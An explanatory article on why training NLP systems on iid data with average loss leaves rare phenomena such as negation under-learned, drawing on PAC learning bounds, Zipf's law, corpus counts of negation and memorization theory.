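# Why training on independent, identically distributed data leaves rare linguistic phenomena under-learned in NLP

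## The learning model behind NLP and the argument against it

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with programs for human language, such as those that translate text, answer questions, or sort documents by topic or opinion. Since the 1990s, most NLP researchers have built these programs by machine learning rather than by writing out rules. They collect examples of language, often with the correct answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the program until it makes few mistakes on average across these examples, which come at random from one source.

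Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, argued that with this averaging, mistakes on a rare linguistic phenomenon hardly raise the average error, so a program can get the phenomenon wrong almost every time and still score well. Their example was negation, expressed by words such as "not" and "never". The argument combines arithmetic with claims about how real systems behave. It is an argument against a particular mathematical model of learning, so this section explains that model first.

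### Training a sentiment classifier

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In sentiment analysis of film reviews, the input is a sentence and the label is positive or negative. *Build It, Break It*, the website of a 2017 competition for such systems, gives "The acting is superb" as a positive example and "This movie tried to be entertaining but failed" as a negative one.

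Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labeled sentences. *A Course in Machine Learning* (Daumé, 2012), a textbook by a co-author of the 2017 paper, describes the usual split as 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing. The classifier learns its parameters, such as how strongly each word counts for or against the film, from the 700 training sentences. The researcher uses the 100 development sentences to choose settings that training cannot, and reads through the classifier's mistakes on them to see what is going wrong. The 200 test sentences are reserved for the end. Daumé's rule is never to look at them, even once, because a researcher who has seen them will start designing the classifier to do well on them.

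In training, a loss function measures how bad a mistake is. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. It is a uniform loss because every example and every kind of mistake counts the same. Labeling a rave review negative counts as much as labeling a hostile one positive, and an error on a sentence containing "not" counts as much as an error on any other sentence.

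The average loss over the training set is the empirical risk:

L_S(f) = (1/m) × [ℓ(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + ℓ(yₘ, f(xₘ))]

Here f is the classifier, m is the number of training examples, xᵢ is a sentence, yᵢ is its true label and ℓ is the loss. A classifier that mislabels 35 of the 700 training sentences has an empirical risk of 5%. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the classifier with the lowest empirical risk from all those under consideration. Researchers train neural networks on a smoother loss than zero-one loss, but they average it the same way.

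The aim in training a classifier f is a low expected loss on future sentences, L_D(f), where D is the probability distribution that produces pairs of sentences and labels. The researcher does not know D and has only a sample from it, such as 700 labeled sentences. To generalize from the sample to future sentences, the researcher assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that every training and test example is drawn independently from the same D.

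Both halves of the assumption can fail. Two sentences from one review are not independent, because they share an author and a film. Daumé warns that in text problems the independent draws are usually the documents, not the words inside them. The data are also not identically distributed when a classifier trained on film reviews is run on restaurant reviews. If both halves hold, the error on the 200 test sentences is a fair estimate of the error on all future ones.

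### What PAC learning guarantees

The standard explanation of why low error on past examples should mean low error on new ones goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). This paper on learning without explicit programming defined what later became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In its modern form, the definition concerns a class H of possible rules, one of which gives the true labels. H is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm that, for every distribution D and any choice of the true rule, uses enough iid examples to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error on D is at most ε.

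The accuracy parameter ε is the error rate the user will tolerate on future examples, which is the "approximately" in "probably approximately correct". The confidence parameter δ allows for an unrepresentative sample, since 700 random sentences could all happen to be odd ones, and this is the "probably". Valiant's own version used 1/h for both, though he noted that separate parameters would be more precise. It also required the algorithm to run in feasible time and return a rule that produces no false positives.

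If H is finite, the following number of examples is enough for empirical risk minimization to succeed:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

In this bound, m is the number of training examples, |H| is the number of rules in the class and ln is the natural logarithm. A bad rule, meaning one with an error above ε, labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so its chance of getting all m training examples right is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets every training example right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound. Multiplying the probabilities for the m examples assumes that the examples are independent, and inferring future error from training error assumes that training and future examples come from the same distribution.

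For the film reviews, suppose each rule in H gives every one of 1,000 common words a vote of +1 or −1 and assigns the sentence whichever label gets more votes. There are 2^1000 such rules, so ln|H| is about 693. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, the bound is 13,956 sentences. Cutting δ to 0.0001 for greater confidence adds only 92 sentences, but halving ε for greater accuracy doubles the total.

The guarantee doesn't limit where the remaining 5% of mistakes fall. They could be spread evenly over the language or all fall on one kind of sentence. The learning model has allowed rare cases to be neglected from the beginning, as an illustration in Valiant's paper shows. An urn holds many marbles of S different types, and someone wants a sample that includes the types of all but 1% of the marbles. With 50 types, about 10,900 draws are enough to get such a sample with a probability above 99%, however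 common or rare the individual types are. But the sample may still miss some types, possibly many, so long as together they make up less than 1% of the urn.

All this assumes that H contains a perfect rule. In *A Generalization Theory based on Independent and Task-Identically Distributed Assumption*, Zheng, Sang and colleagues (2019) list this and iid as the two assumptions behind PAC learning, and consider neither natural in practice. The assumption of a perfect rule is plainly too strong for film reviews, because two readers can disagree about whether a sentence is praise, and then no rule will match both.

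Another problem is that no word-voting rule can correctly label all four of "superb", "not superb", "awful" and "not awful". The word "not" has to lower the score in the first pair and raise it in the second, but a word-voting rule gives it one fixed vote.

For such cases there is a weaker guarantee, agnostic PAC learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule's error is at most ε above that of the best rule in the class:

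L_D(h) ≤ min L_D(h′) + ε, with the minimum over all h′ in H

(The letter h now stands for a rule.) This guarantee requires more data, because the standard bound for a finite class grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For the word-voting rules, the bound is about 559,000 sentences at the same ε and δ. The guarantee compares the learner only with other word-voting rules. If the best of them misreads negated sentences, a learner can meet the guarantee in full and misread them too, and more training data will not change that.

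### How NLP took over the assumptions

Researchers who use these assumptions seldom spell them out. Lauer (1995) did so in a doctoral thesis, *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, while trying to predict how much text a statistical language system needs. To make any prediction, Lauer had to assume that training and test data come from the same distributions and that training examples are independent. Lauer remarked that almost everyone in the field made the independence assumption, and that it was "often violated".

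Lauer's results also show that a kind of input missing from the training data matters only as much as it is likely to appear in the test. Lauer sorts inputs into bins, each holding inputs that the system cannot tell apart, and considers a simple learner that gives each bin its most frequent answer. Three to five training examples per bin are generally sufficient. Some bins will get no examples, but Lauer calculated that with an average of three per bin, fewer than 5% of test inputs would fall into an empty one.

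The 5% figure is too optimistic because Lauer wrongly took equally common bins to be the worst case. Suppose there are 1,000 bins and 3,000 training examples, and one bin receives two-thirds of all inputs while the other 999 share the rest evenly. Then about 12% of test inputs land in a bin for which the learner has no examples. A long tail of rare inputs can therefore leave more test inputs without training examples than the thesis allowed for, even when every assumption holds.

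Evaluation followed the same model. According to *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language* (2012), the dominant way to test a model apart from any application was to compare its predictions on unseen data with human experts' labels. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) reported that researchers had measured generalisation with random train–test splits for decades. It also cited a number of recent studies in which models with near-perfect scores on such splits failed badly elsewhere.

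The practice of training and testing on the same distribution continued with large pretrained models. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, describes the routine that had become standard by then. Researchers first train a model to predict words in a corpus of any size, then fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of a particular task, and finally test it on data from the same distribution as those examples. Linzen objects that this rewards models for learning the fine statistical detail of one dataset, whether or not that detail holds for the task in general.

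More recently, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, called the iid assumption "broken beyond repair" for evaluating generative AI. One reason is that a good test of a system trained on much of the internet should not resemble its training data. Another is that each reply in a conversation depends on the replies before it. The paper deals with evaluation, however, and developers still pretrain language models by lowering an average loss over a corpus, so the 2017 argument about training still applies.

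### The 2017 argument

The argument began at a 2016 workshop on representation learning, held at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. During a panel, the NLP researcher Chris Dyer asserted that one could construct an example that would make any given linguistically naive model fail. According to *Build It, Break It*, most of the panelists agreed, and the organisers were struck by how flippant the panelists were about it. (Dyer is listed as the moderator on the website but as a panelist in the paper's acknowledgements.) This is only expert opinion, though it came from people who built such systems. Ettinger and colleagues responded with a workshop and a contest in which some teams built systems and others tried to break them.

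Their paper makes the case in a few paragraphs of prose. Laid out as premises, it runs like this:

1. NLP researchers train and judge systems by their average error on examples from one distribution.
2. A phenomenon that is rare in that distribution barely moves the average.
3. A uniform loss adds to the neglect, because a mistake on the rare phenomenon costs no more than any other mistake.
4. Systems therefore learn to ignore such phenomena, and they break when one occurs.
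5. Development data from the same distribution contain few cases, so error analysis is unlikely to bring the problem to light.

The authors call the phenomena that get lost "tail phenomena", meaning those that occur in only a small share of a dataset. They attribute the neglect partly to designers, who do not usually build systems with the tail in mind, and partly to training. For example, they describe a system "ignoring negations because they are relatively infrequent" and because they typically have little effect on the loss. In the film reviews, such a system would give "The acting is not superb" the same label as "The acting is superb". They add that people do much better, since even young children draw distinctions for which they have heard little evidence. Another worry is practical, since users will try to break a system for fun once it is public.

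The first premise is a claim about what researchers do, and the record from Lauer onwards supports it. It is less a complaint about iid sampling itself than the paper's wording suggests. Valiant's guarantee holds for every distribution, so a researcher who sampled from a distribution of only negated sentences would get the same guarantee for negation. But PAC learning's guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the data. The choice of corpus therefore matters a lot, and researchers often choose whatever is available.

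Premise 2 follows from arithmetic. A phenomenon's contribution to the average error is its share of the examples multiplied by the error rate on those examples, so the contribution cannot exceed that share. Whether negation is rare has to be determined by counting, and the paper gives no count.

The third premise combines arithmetic with a value judgement that some mistakes should count more than others. Daumé's textbook illustrates the same problem with a well-known example. If only 0.1% of credit card transactions are fraudulent, most learning algorithms will label every transaction legitimate and be wrong 0.1% of the time. Daumé blames the person who set the problem, who asked for accuracy but wanted something else. The parallel with negation is imperfect because fraud is a label, while negation is a property of the input. Measures such as the F-score, which combines the share of frauds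 a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, reveal when a system never predicts fraud. But negated sentences can be positive or negative, so the score for each label may look good even if the system ignores every "not".

Premise 5 also rests partly on arithmetic. If a phenomenon occurs in 1% of sentences, a random development set of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. But researchers don't have to rely on random development data, and the paper itself cites earlier datasets that linguists built around particular phenomena.

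The remaining premise, premise 4, is empirical and does not follow from the mathematics. If two classifiers differ only in that one of them handles the negated training sentences correctly, empirical risk minimization picks that one, however few those sentences are, because they still affect the average. A system that ignores negation must therefore do so for some other reason. Its class of rules may be unable to represent negation, as with the word-voters. The sample may hold too few cases to separate the right rule from a wrong one, or training may stop before the rare cases have had much influence. Each of these depends on the model and the data, and the 2017 paper's opening argument includes no measurements of them.

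## How rare negation and other phenomena are in language data

Linguists had been counting English negatives for decades when Ettinger and colleagues called negation infrequent, and NLP researchers have also counted them in many of their training and test datasets. The share of sentences containing a negative ranges from about one in 180 to nearly one in three, depending on the text.

### Zipf's law and the long tail

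Word frequencies are extremely uneven. In a large body of text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. This is Zipf's law, which the linguist George Kingsley Zipf described in the 1930s. According to *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026), it holds in almost all languages and goes back to a finding that Estoup published in 1916.

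In its ideal form, the law gives each word's share of the text:

p(r) = 1 / (r × H), with H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

Here r is the word's rank and N is the number of different words. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, H is about 11.4. The most common word makes up 8.8% of the text and the tenth makes up 0.88%. The ten-thousandth appears once in about 114,000 words.

By this formula, the top 100 words make up 46% of the text. (In the Oxford English Corpus, which has more than two billion words, the top 100 make up about half.) The 40,000 words below rank 10,000 make up another 14%, although each is very rare. If every word were drawn independently, a 20-word sentence would have a 95% chance of containing at least one of these 40,000.

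The last two figures are probably too high, because *Zipf's law in 50 languages* (2018) found that the rarest words in all 50 languages are less frequent than the formula predicts. Even so, most sentences contain something rare, although hardly any contain a particular rare word. A system can therefore fail on thousands of rare words that each barely affect its overall performance, even though much of its input contains at least one of them.

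Zipf's law describes word frequencies. Grammatical constructions also vary widely in frequency, but the only way to know whether a given construction is rare is to count how often it occurs.

### Rare in what sense

Some phenomena are rare in the language itself. One is contrastive negation, as in "not once but twice", where a speaker rejects one thing and offers another in its place. Silvennoinen, in *Not only apples but also oranges*, cites counts by the linguist Gunnel Tottie where it made up 5% of negatives in speech and 4% in writing. These percentages are rough because they come from only 35 cases. The construction "let alone" is also rare. An ordinary sample of English must be very large to contain many examples of such phenomena.

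Other phenomena are common in the language but rare in a dataset because of the sources of its text. The dataset's makers can correct this by choosing different sources.

A phenomenon can also be common in a dataset but rarely affect the right answer, so a system can ignore it and still be right almost every time. More text of the same kind helps little, because the system can usually ignore the phenomenon there too. The dataset's makers would have to ask different questions or select the examples in which the phenomenon affects the answer.

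### Negatives in speech and writing

Negation is not rare in English. Tottie found 27.6 negatives per 1,000 words in spoken British English and 12.8 in written, using a sample of 50,000 words for each, as Iyeiri, Yaguchi and Baba report in *Negation and Speech Style in Professional American English*. Even at the lower rate, negatives taken together are as frequent as the seventh most common word under the ideal formula.

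Later counts of speech are similar. Palacios Martínez's *The Expression of Negation in the Language of British Teenagers* reports 22.7 negatives per 1,000 words among adults and 33.0 among London teenagers. It also cites a figure of 22.2 from a large grammar of English by Biber and colleagues (1999). In that grammar, conversation has the most negatives, followed by fiction, news and academic writing.

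Biber and colleagues suggest that conversation has so many negatives because it invites disagreement and is full of verbs such as "know", "think" and "want", which speakers often negate. In an extreme case, the White House press conferences that Iyeiri and colleagues studied, men negated "know" 32.5% of the time and women 40.5%.

At the other extreme, the 6,000 research abstracts in *The datasets do not agree* (Jiang and Hyland, 2022) contain only 4.22 negatives per 1,000 words, or about two for every three abstracts. That is roughly an eighth of the teenagers' rate, though the two studies did not count exactly the same words.

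NLP researchers usually measure how common negation is by counting the sentences that contain it. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, ran an automatic negation detector over several million English sentences. The detector found negation in 22.6% to 29.9% of the sentences in online reviews, conversations and books, compared with 17.1% in OntoNotes (a standard research corpus) and 8.7% in Wikipedia.

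The two ways of counting give roughly similar results. If sentences average 20 words, Tottie's written rate is about one negative in four sentences. Counted by sentence, however, books (28.5%) have slightly more negation than spoken conversation (27.4%), probably because spoken sentences are shorter and so each is less likely to contain a negative.

Misra, Bhuiyan and colleagues found negation words in 26% of 89,552 customer-service tweets (*Using Structured Representation and Data*, 2019). They also quote Tottie's figure for negation in written language as 12.8%, apparently a mistake for 12.8 per 1,000 words.

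### Why picture captions have so few

The differences between kinds of text have a common explanation in pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Reviewing earlier work by Tottie and others in *Don't get me wrong!*, Herriman says that people typically deny something when they think their audience might otherwise believe it. "My T-shirt is not yellow" is an odd remark unless someone has reason to think the shirt is yellow. Opinion columnists have plenty of beliefs to reject, and Herriman counted 288 negatives in about 20,000 words of opinion columns.

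Negation is rare in image captions because people describing a photograph have little to deny. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, searched Flickr30K, a set of photographs with five captions each, for negative words, including "without" and verbs such as "lack". They found 896 matching captions (0.56% of the total), 31 of which were false alarms. The rate in MS COCO, another caption dataset, was 0.54%.

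The writers of these captions had instructions to describe only what they could see, and they mostly mentioned an absence when it was unexpected. In 282 of the negative captions, someone has no shirt on, and in 59, someone has no shoes. Using a negative was also a matter of personal choice. For 86% of the photographs with a negative caption, only one of the five writers used one.

Even within this small set, frequencies fall roughly as Zipf's law predicts, at least for the most common words. "No" occurs 371 times, "not" 198 times and "without" 141 times, but "never" occurs only five times and "nobody" once. A system that learned English from these captions would have almost no evidence about "nobody", an everyday word.

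Captions also became training data for natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI, a large dataset for this task, took the first text of each pair from picture captions, and Hossain and colleagues found negation in only 1.19% of its sentences. The share was 22.6% in MNLI, a dataset for the same task with texts from ten genres, including fiction and conversation. The choice of text thus changed the frequency of negation 19-fold. Some of MNLI's negatives may be artificial, however, because people asked to write a contradiction tend to use "not".

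### Negation in eight task datasets

*An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) gives the fullest count for other tasks. It covers eight English datasets, using a detector that recognised words such as "impossible", "careless" and "deny" as well as "not" and "never". In seven of the datasets, 0.8% to 16% of sentences contained negation, below the range of 22.6% to 29.9% taken from the 2020 study for comparison.

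They then read the examples with negation in the validation (development) sets and asked whether removing the negation would change the correct answer. If it would, the negation is label-changing, which they call "important". For QQP, they read a sample of 1,000 examples. COPA's validation set had no negation.

The table gives their results. The last column, worked out from their percentages, is the approximate number of label-changing examples they found.

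| Dataset | Task | Sentences with negation | Negations one can ignore | Label-changing examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CommonsenseQA | Answer a multiple-choice question | 14.5% | 45.1% | 101 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 0.8% | – | 0 |
| QQP | Decide whether two questions mean the same | 8.1% | 97.4% | 26 |
| STS-B | Rate how similar two texts are | 7.1% | 95.6% | 10 |
| QNLI | Decide whether a text answers a question | 8.7% | 97.7% | 20 |
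| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense twice | 8.2% | 100% | 0 |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 26.2% | 100% | 0 |
| SST-2 | Label a film review positive or negative | 16.0% | 63% | 97 |

The shortage of negation is partly due to the choice of comparison. The range for general English excludes the 2020 study's figure for Wikipedia, which is the source of QNLI's answer texts and has almost exactly the same rate of negation as QNLI. CommonsenseQA consists of questions, and its rate of 14.5% is not far below that of questions in general English, where only 15.8% to 20.2% contain negation. But negation is much rarer in COPA and QQP, even compared with ordinary questions.

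SST-2 is the dataset closest to the film-review example of 2017, but its 16% figure understates how common negation is in whole review sentences. Most of its training examples are phrases cut from those sentences, and short phrases are less likely to contain negation. Of the 872 whole sentences in the validation set, 263 (30%) contain negation, about the same as the 29% that the 2020 study found in film reviews generally.

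The share of negations that one can ignore without changing the label depends heavily on the task. In SST-2, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" is negative, and would be positive without the "not". But a review that calls a film's "unrelenting" wretchedness exhausting is negative with or without the "un-". In QNLI, one can ignore nearly all the negations, because whether a text answers a question seldom depends on them. For example, one question asks when Lavoisier published his work on combustion, and the text reports an experiment with no overall increase in weight. The text would not answer the question even without the "no".

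A dataset can contain a normal amount of negation without the negation affecting the answers. WSC has as much negation as general English, but the answer didn't depend on it in any of the 52 validation examples that contained it. In a 2020 study, Hossain and colleagues read 100 pairs with negation from each of three inference datasets. They judged that one could ignore the negation in 52% of the pairs from MNLI, 48% from SNLI and 76% from RTE, an older and smaller dataset.

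### How RoBERTa did on these examples

In the 2022 study, Hossain and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on each dataset. They scored it mostly by macro F1, the average of the F-scores for the different labels, where 1 is a perfect score. On QNLI, the model scored only slightly lower on examples with negation (0.91) than on examples without it (0.93).

The gap was much wider when they separated the negations by their effect on the answer. RoBERTa scored 0.92 on the QNLI examples where the negation did not change the answer, but only 0.67 on those where it did. The corresponding scores were 0.92 and 0.73 on QQP, 0.62 and 0.47 on CommonsenseQA, and 0.95 and 0.86 on SST-2.

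These scores are out of date, since current models are far stronger than RoBERTa. They are still relevant to the 2017 argument against the training routine, because RoBERTa was a typical product of that routine. But the most striking score, 0.67 on QNLI, comes from only about 20 examples, so a few different answers would have changed it noticeably. The CommonsenseQA and SST-2 results are more reliable because they come from about 100 label-changing examples each.

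The scores also give only limited support to the idea that models neglect negation because it seldom matters. They dropped by similar amounts in CommonsenseQA (24%) and QQP (21%), even though more than half of the negations in CommonsenseQA change the answer and fewer than 3% do in QQP. If that idea were the whole explanation, the drop should be much smaller in CommonsenseQA than in QQP. Hossain and colleagues concluded that the share of negations that can be ignored is only a weak indicator of how poorly a model will handle negation, and that handling it well may take more powerful models as well as new datasets.

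### What this does to the 2017 example

Negation is rare in many task datasets, though not in English generally. Ettinger and colleagues' description fits a dataset built on captions, which contains few negatives of any kind. It also fits QNLI, where negation is fairly common but changes the label in only about 0.4% of the 5,463 validation examples. A system could therefore ignore negation in QNLI with almost no effect on its average loss.

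The rarity explanation does not fit film reviews, although the 2017 contest used them. About 11% of SST-2's validation sentences contain a label-changing negation. A classifier that handled everything else perfectly but ignored negation would get all of those wrong, a large loss on a task where RoBERTa scored above 0.9. Training examples are not scarce either. If the training phrases resemble the validation sentences in this respect, about 4,000 of them contain a label-changing negation. RoBERTa scored 0.86 on sentences with such negations, so it had not learned to ignore them.

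Scarcity is an even weaker explanation for failures in large language models, because they learn mainly from general text, where negatives are plentiful. A better example for the 2017 argument would be contrastive negation, which is rare in the language itself. Tottie's figures imply that contrastive negation occurs only about once in 2,000 words of writing.

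## What a low average error allows on a rare phenomenon

If sentences average 20 words, contrastive negation occurs in about 1% of written sentences. Ettinger and colleagues wrote that, under the standard learning model, a phenomenon that is rare enough in a corpus is "not worth addressing". Whether 1% is rare enough depends on how much average error the user will accept.

### Splitting the average error

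Let p be the share of examples that contain a phenomenon. The phenomenon error is the error rate on those examples alone. Then:

average error = p × phenomenon error + (1 − p) × error elsewhere

The last term cannot be negative. If the average error is at most ε, it follows that:

phenomenon error ≤ ε/p

A classifier reaches this limit when all its mistakes fall on the phenomenon. When p is no larger than ε, the limit is 100% or more, so the classifier could get every example of the phenomenon wrong. The table applies the limit to contrastive negation and to the label-changing negations in two datasets from the previous section, SST-2 (film reviews) and QNLI (questions paired with possible answers).

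| Phenomenon | Share of examples | Highest phenomenon error if ε = 5% | If ε = 1% | If ε = 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Label-changing negation in SST-2 | 11% | 45% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Contrastive negation in writing | 1% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Label-changing negation in QNLI | 0.4% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

A classifier with 99% accuracy could therefore misclassify every sentence that contains contrastive negation. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) states the same ratio for groups of any kind. Its example is a model that predicts patient outcomes, where a guarantee about the average patient "says little" about older patients or those at a particular clinic.

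A classifier with a low average error can neglect any one rare phenomenon, but the same sum limits how much it can neglect in total. If several phenomena never occur together, the shares of those it always gets wrong cannot add up to more than ε. At an average error of 5%, it could fail completely on five phenomena that each make up 1% of the data, but not on six.

All this assumes that the average error can fall to ε. When no rule is perfect, the agnostic guarantee only brings the error to within ε of the best available rule's. The phenomenon error is then at most the best rule's error plus ε, all divided by p. If readers disagree about so many reviews that even the best rule is wrong on 5% of them, the guarantee can't rule out total failure on contrastive negation, however much data the researcher collects.

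### What ignoring negation would cost

Suppose a system answers every question as if the negation were not there, but otherwise makes no mistakes. In a task with two labels, it fails on exactly the label-changing negations. Multiplying the rates that Hossain and colleagues published in 2022 gives a first estimate of its average error:

- QNLI: 8.7% with negation × 2.3% label-changing = 0.2%
- SST-2: 16% with negation × 37% label-changing = 5.9%

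The first number in each of these products is a share of all the sentences or phrases in the dataset, while the second is a share of the validation examples that contain negation. Each QNLI example pairs a question with a text, and 15.6% of the validation examples have a negation in at least one of the two. Counting only validation examples gives the shares in the table above, 0.4% for QNLI and 11% for SST-2, which are roughly double the first estimates.

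A researcher could easily miss the problem in QNLI even when testing the examples with negation separately, because the system would get 97.7% of them right. It would fail only on the examples where negation changes the label, and it would get all of those wrong. The relevant p in QNLI is therefore the 0.4% of examples where negation changes the label, not the 15.6% that contain negation.

Ignoring a rare phenomenon adds little to a model's average error, which allows the model to ignore it but doesn't cause it to. On the QNLI examples where negation changes the label, a system that ignored negation would score 0, and one that guessed at random would score about 0.5. RoBERTa scored 0.67, so it was not simply ignoring negation, though with so few examples it is hard to distinguish its score from guessing.

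### How many examples a guarantee takes

To guarantee a phenomenon error of at most η, a researcher can set ε to pη. The bound for a finite class of rules then becomes:

m ≥ (1/(pη))(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

The required sample grows in proportion to 1/p. For the word-voting rules of the first section, 13,956 sentences were enough to guarantee an average error of 5% with 99% confidence. Guaranteeing 5% on contrastive negation takes about 1.4 million. (Both figures assume that one of the rules is perfect. No word-voting rule is perfect on negation, but the factor of 1/p is the same for any class.)

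About 14,000 of those 1.4 million sentences would contain contrastive negation, nearly as many as the original guarantee required in total. So in this theory, a rare phenomenon is no harder to learn from its own examples than a common one, but someone has to label 99 other sentences for each useful one.

Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, obtain the same dependence for many groups of inputs at once, provided that for each group some rule makes no errors. The error on a group then falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples from that group. Without such rules, the excess error falls only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

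### Feldman's long-tail theorem

A classifier can neglect one rare phenomenon with little effect on its average error, but language has many rare phenomena. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out how much neglecting them all adds to the error. Feldman wanted to explain why neural networks fit nearly all their training examples, even the odd and mislabeled ones.

In Feldman's model, the data consist of many types of example, such as photographs of one bird species in one setting, and each type has a single correct label. In the simplest version, the learner can't infer a type's label from the other types and isn't given the frequency of each type.

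Take a type that appears exactly once among n training examples. A type with frequency α has a probability of nα(1 − α)^(n−1) of doing so. Weighting each possible frequency by this probability gives the expected frequency of a type seen once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here E is an average over the possible frequencies of a type. If the learner gets the one example wrong, it will also be wrong each time the type comes up again, which happens in a share τ₁ of future examples on average. The theorem adds up these losses:

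expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 types, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones of their type. τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so getting one of these examples wrong raises the expected error by only a thousandth of a percentage point. But if there are ten equally common labels, guessing on all 8,500 adds about 7 points to the error of about 15% that no learner could avoid, because some types never appear in training. With two labels, guessing adds about 4 points to an unavoidable 8.5%.

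The learner also cannot tell which examples are worth fitting. Some types seen once have a frequency near 1/n and will probably appear again in a test set of similar size. Others are so rare that fitting them is almost useless. Both kinds have one example in the training data, so the learner has to fit them all to avoid missing the useful ones.

This result means that a system that ignores the whole tail cannot reach the lowest achievable average error, though it depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman also proves that ignoring examples seen only once adds almost nothing to the average error if every type is either common enough to appear many times or far rarer than 1/n. Zipf's law leaves no such gap between common and very rare types, so ignoring these examples does raise the average error in language, at least for words.

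However, the theorem doesn't show that a system will learn negation. A learner can memorize that "not superb" is negative without learning what "not" does to "awful". Feldman's simplest model doesn't distinguish memorizing an example from learning the phenomenon, because it treats the types as unrelated. Sentences with contrastive negation do follow a common pattern.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extended the result to predicting the next symbol in a sequence, a simplified version of what language models do. In this setting, a learner with near-optimal accuracy must store almost everything about many of the examples it has seen only once, including details irrelevant to the task. They too assume that the types are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language,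 though they expect weaker results to hold without it.

### A test on language tasks

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, tested Feldman's account on three tasks. For the first, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on 6,920 film-review sentences from SST-2. For the other two, they used 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, the inference dataset built on picture captions, and 10,000 questions and answers sorted by topic.

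They estimated how far the model's probability for an example's correct label would fall if that example counted slightly less in training, rather than retraining the model without each example in turn. They call this estimated fall the example's memorization score. A high score means that the model could not easily have worked out the label from the other examples.

The film reviews with the highest memorization scores were unusual for their label. In the top 10% of negative sentences, an average of 35.8% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23.2% for all negative sentences. Two of the six sentences that Zheng and Jiang list as the most memorized contain "no" or "neither". One, labeled positive, calls a film fascinating because it has "no clear-cut hero and no all-out villain". In SNLI, one highly memorized pair required the model to recognize that an iPod is an mp3 player, a combination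 that appeared only once in the training data.

Zheng and Jiang then removed the most memorized 30% of the SST-2 training sentences and retrained the model. Its test accuracy fell by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 when they removed a random 30%. Removing the most memorized examples also hurt performance more than removing random ones in the other two tasks.

The result is in the direction Feldman's theory predicts, but the difference is only 0.74 points, or about 13 of SST-2's 1,821 test sentences. Pretraining may be one reason the effect is small, because a model that has already seen a lot of text can work out the labels of many rare examples without memorizing them. The experiment also doesn't establish that the removed examples were useful because they were rare. Sentences that mix praise and criticism may be informative because they are hard.

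Some of them may also be mislabeled. The most memorized review labeled positive praises the director but complains that the story consists of flashing red lights, a rattling noise and a bump on the head. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this research, criticizes existing work for treating valid but unusual examples and noise as one category. A negated sentence that a model has trouble fitting could be either a valid but unusual example or noise.

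### Whether iid data and PAC learning are to blame

A defender of the standard theory could reply that the theory permits neglect of rare phenomena only because researchers apply it to the wrong distribution. PAC learning's guarantees hold for every distribution. Researchers can also choose a loss that weights some mistakes more heavily, and can make ε as small as necessary.

Suppose a researcher assembles training data in which half the sentences contain contrastive negation. If the average error is ε, the error is at most 2ε on the sentences with contrastive negation and at most 2ε on the rest. To guarantee 5% on both, ε has to be 2.5%, which takes 27,911 labeled sentences instead of the 1.4 million needed when training on ordinary text. The error on ordinary text will then also be at most 5%, because ordinary text is a different mixture of the same two kinds of sentence. The training data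 are still iid, but they come from a distribution that the researcher designed.

For this to work, someone has to know that the phenomenon matters and then find about 14,000 examples of it, which means searching roughly 1.4 million sentences. Searching takes much less work than labeling if a program can recognize the construction. The examples must also resemble the sentences the system will process in use, and sentences that people write on request may not.

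Changing the loss helps less. Counting each mistake on contrastive negation 99 times would give the phenomenon as much weight as everything else together. But it would add no examples, so the learner would have no more evidence about how contrastive negation works. And if several rules fit every training sentence, they all have zero loss under any weights, so reweighting does not favor a rule that handles new cases correctly.

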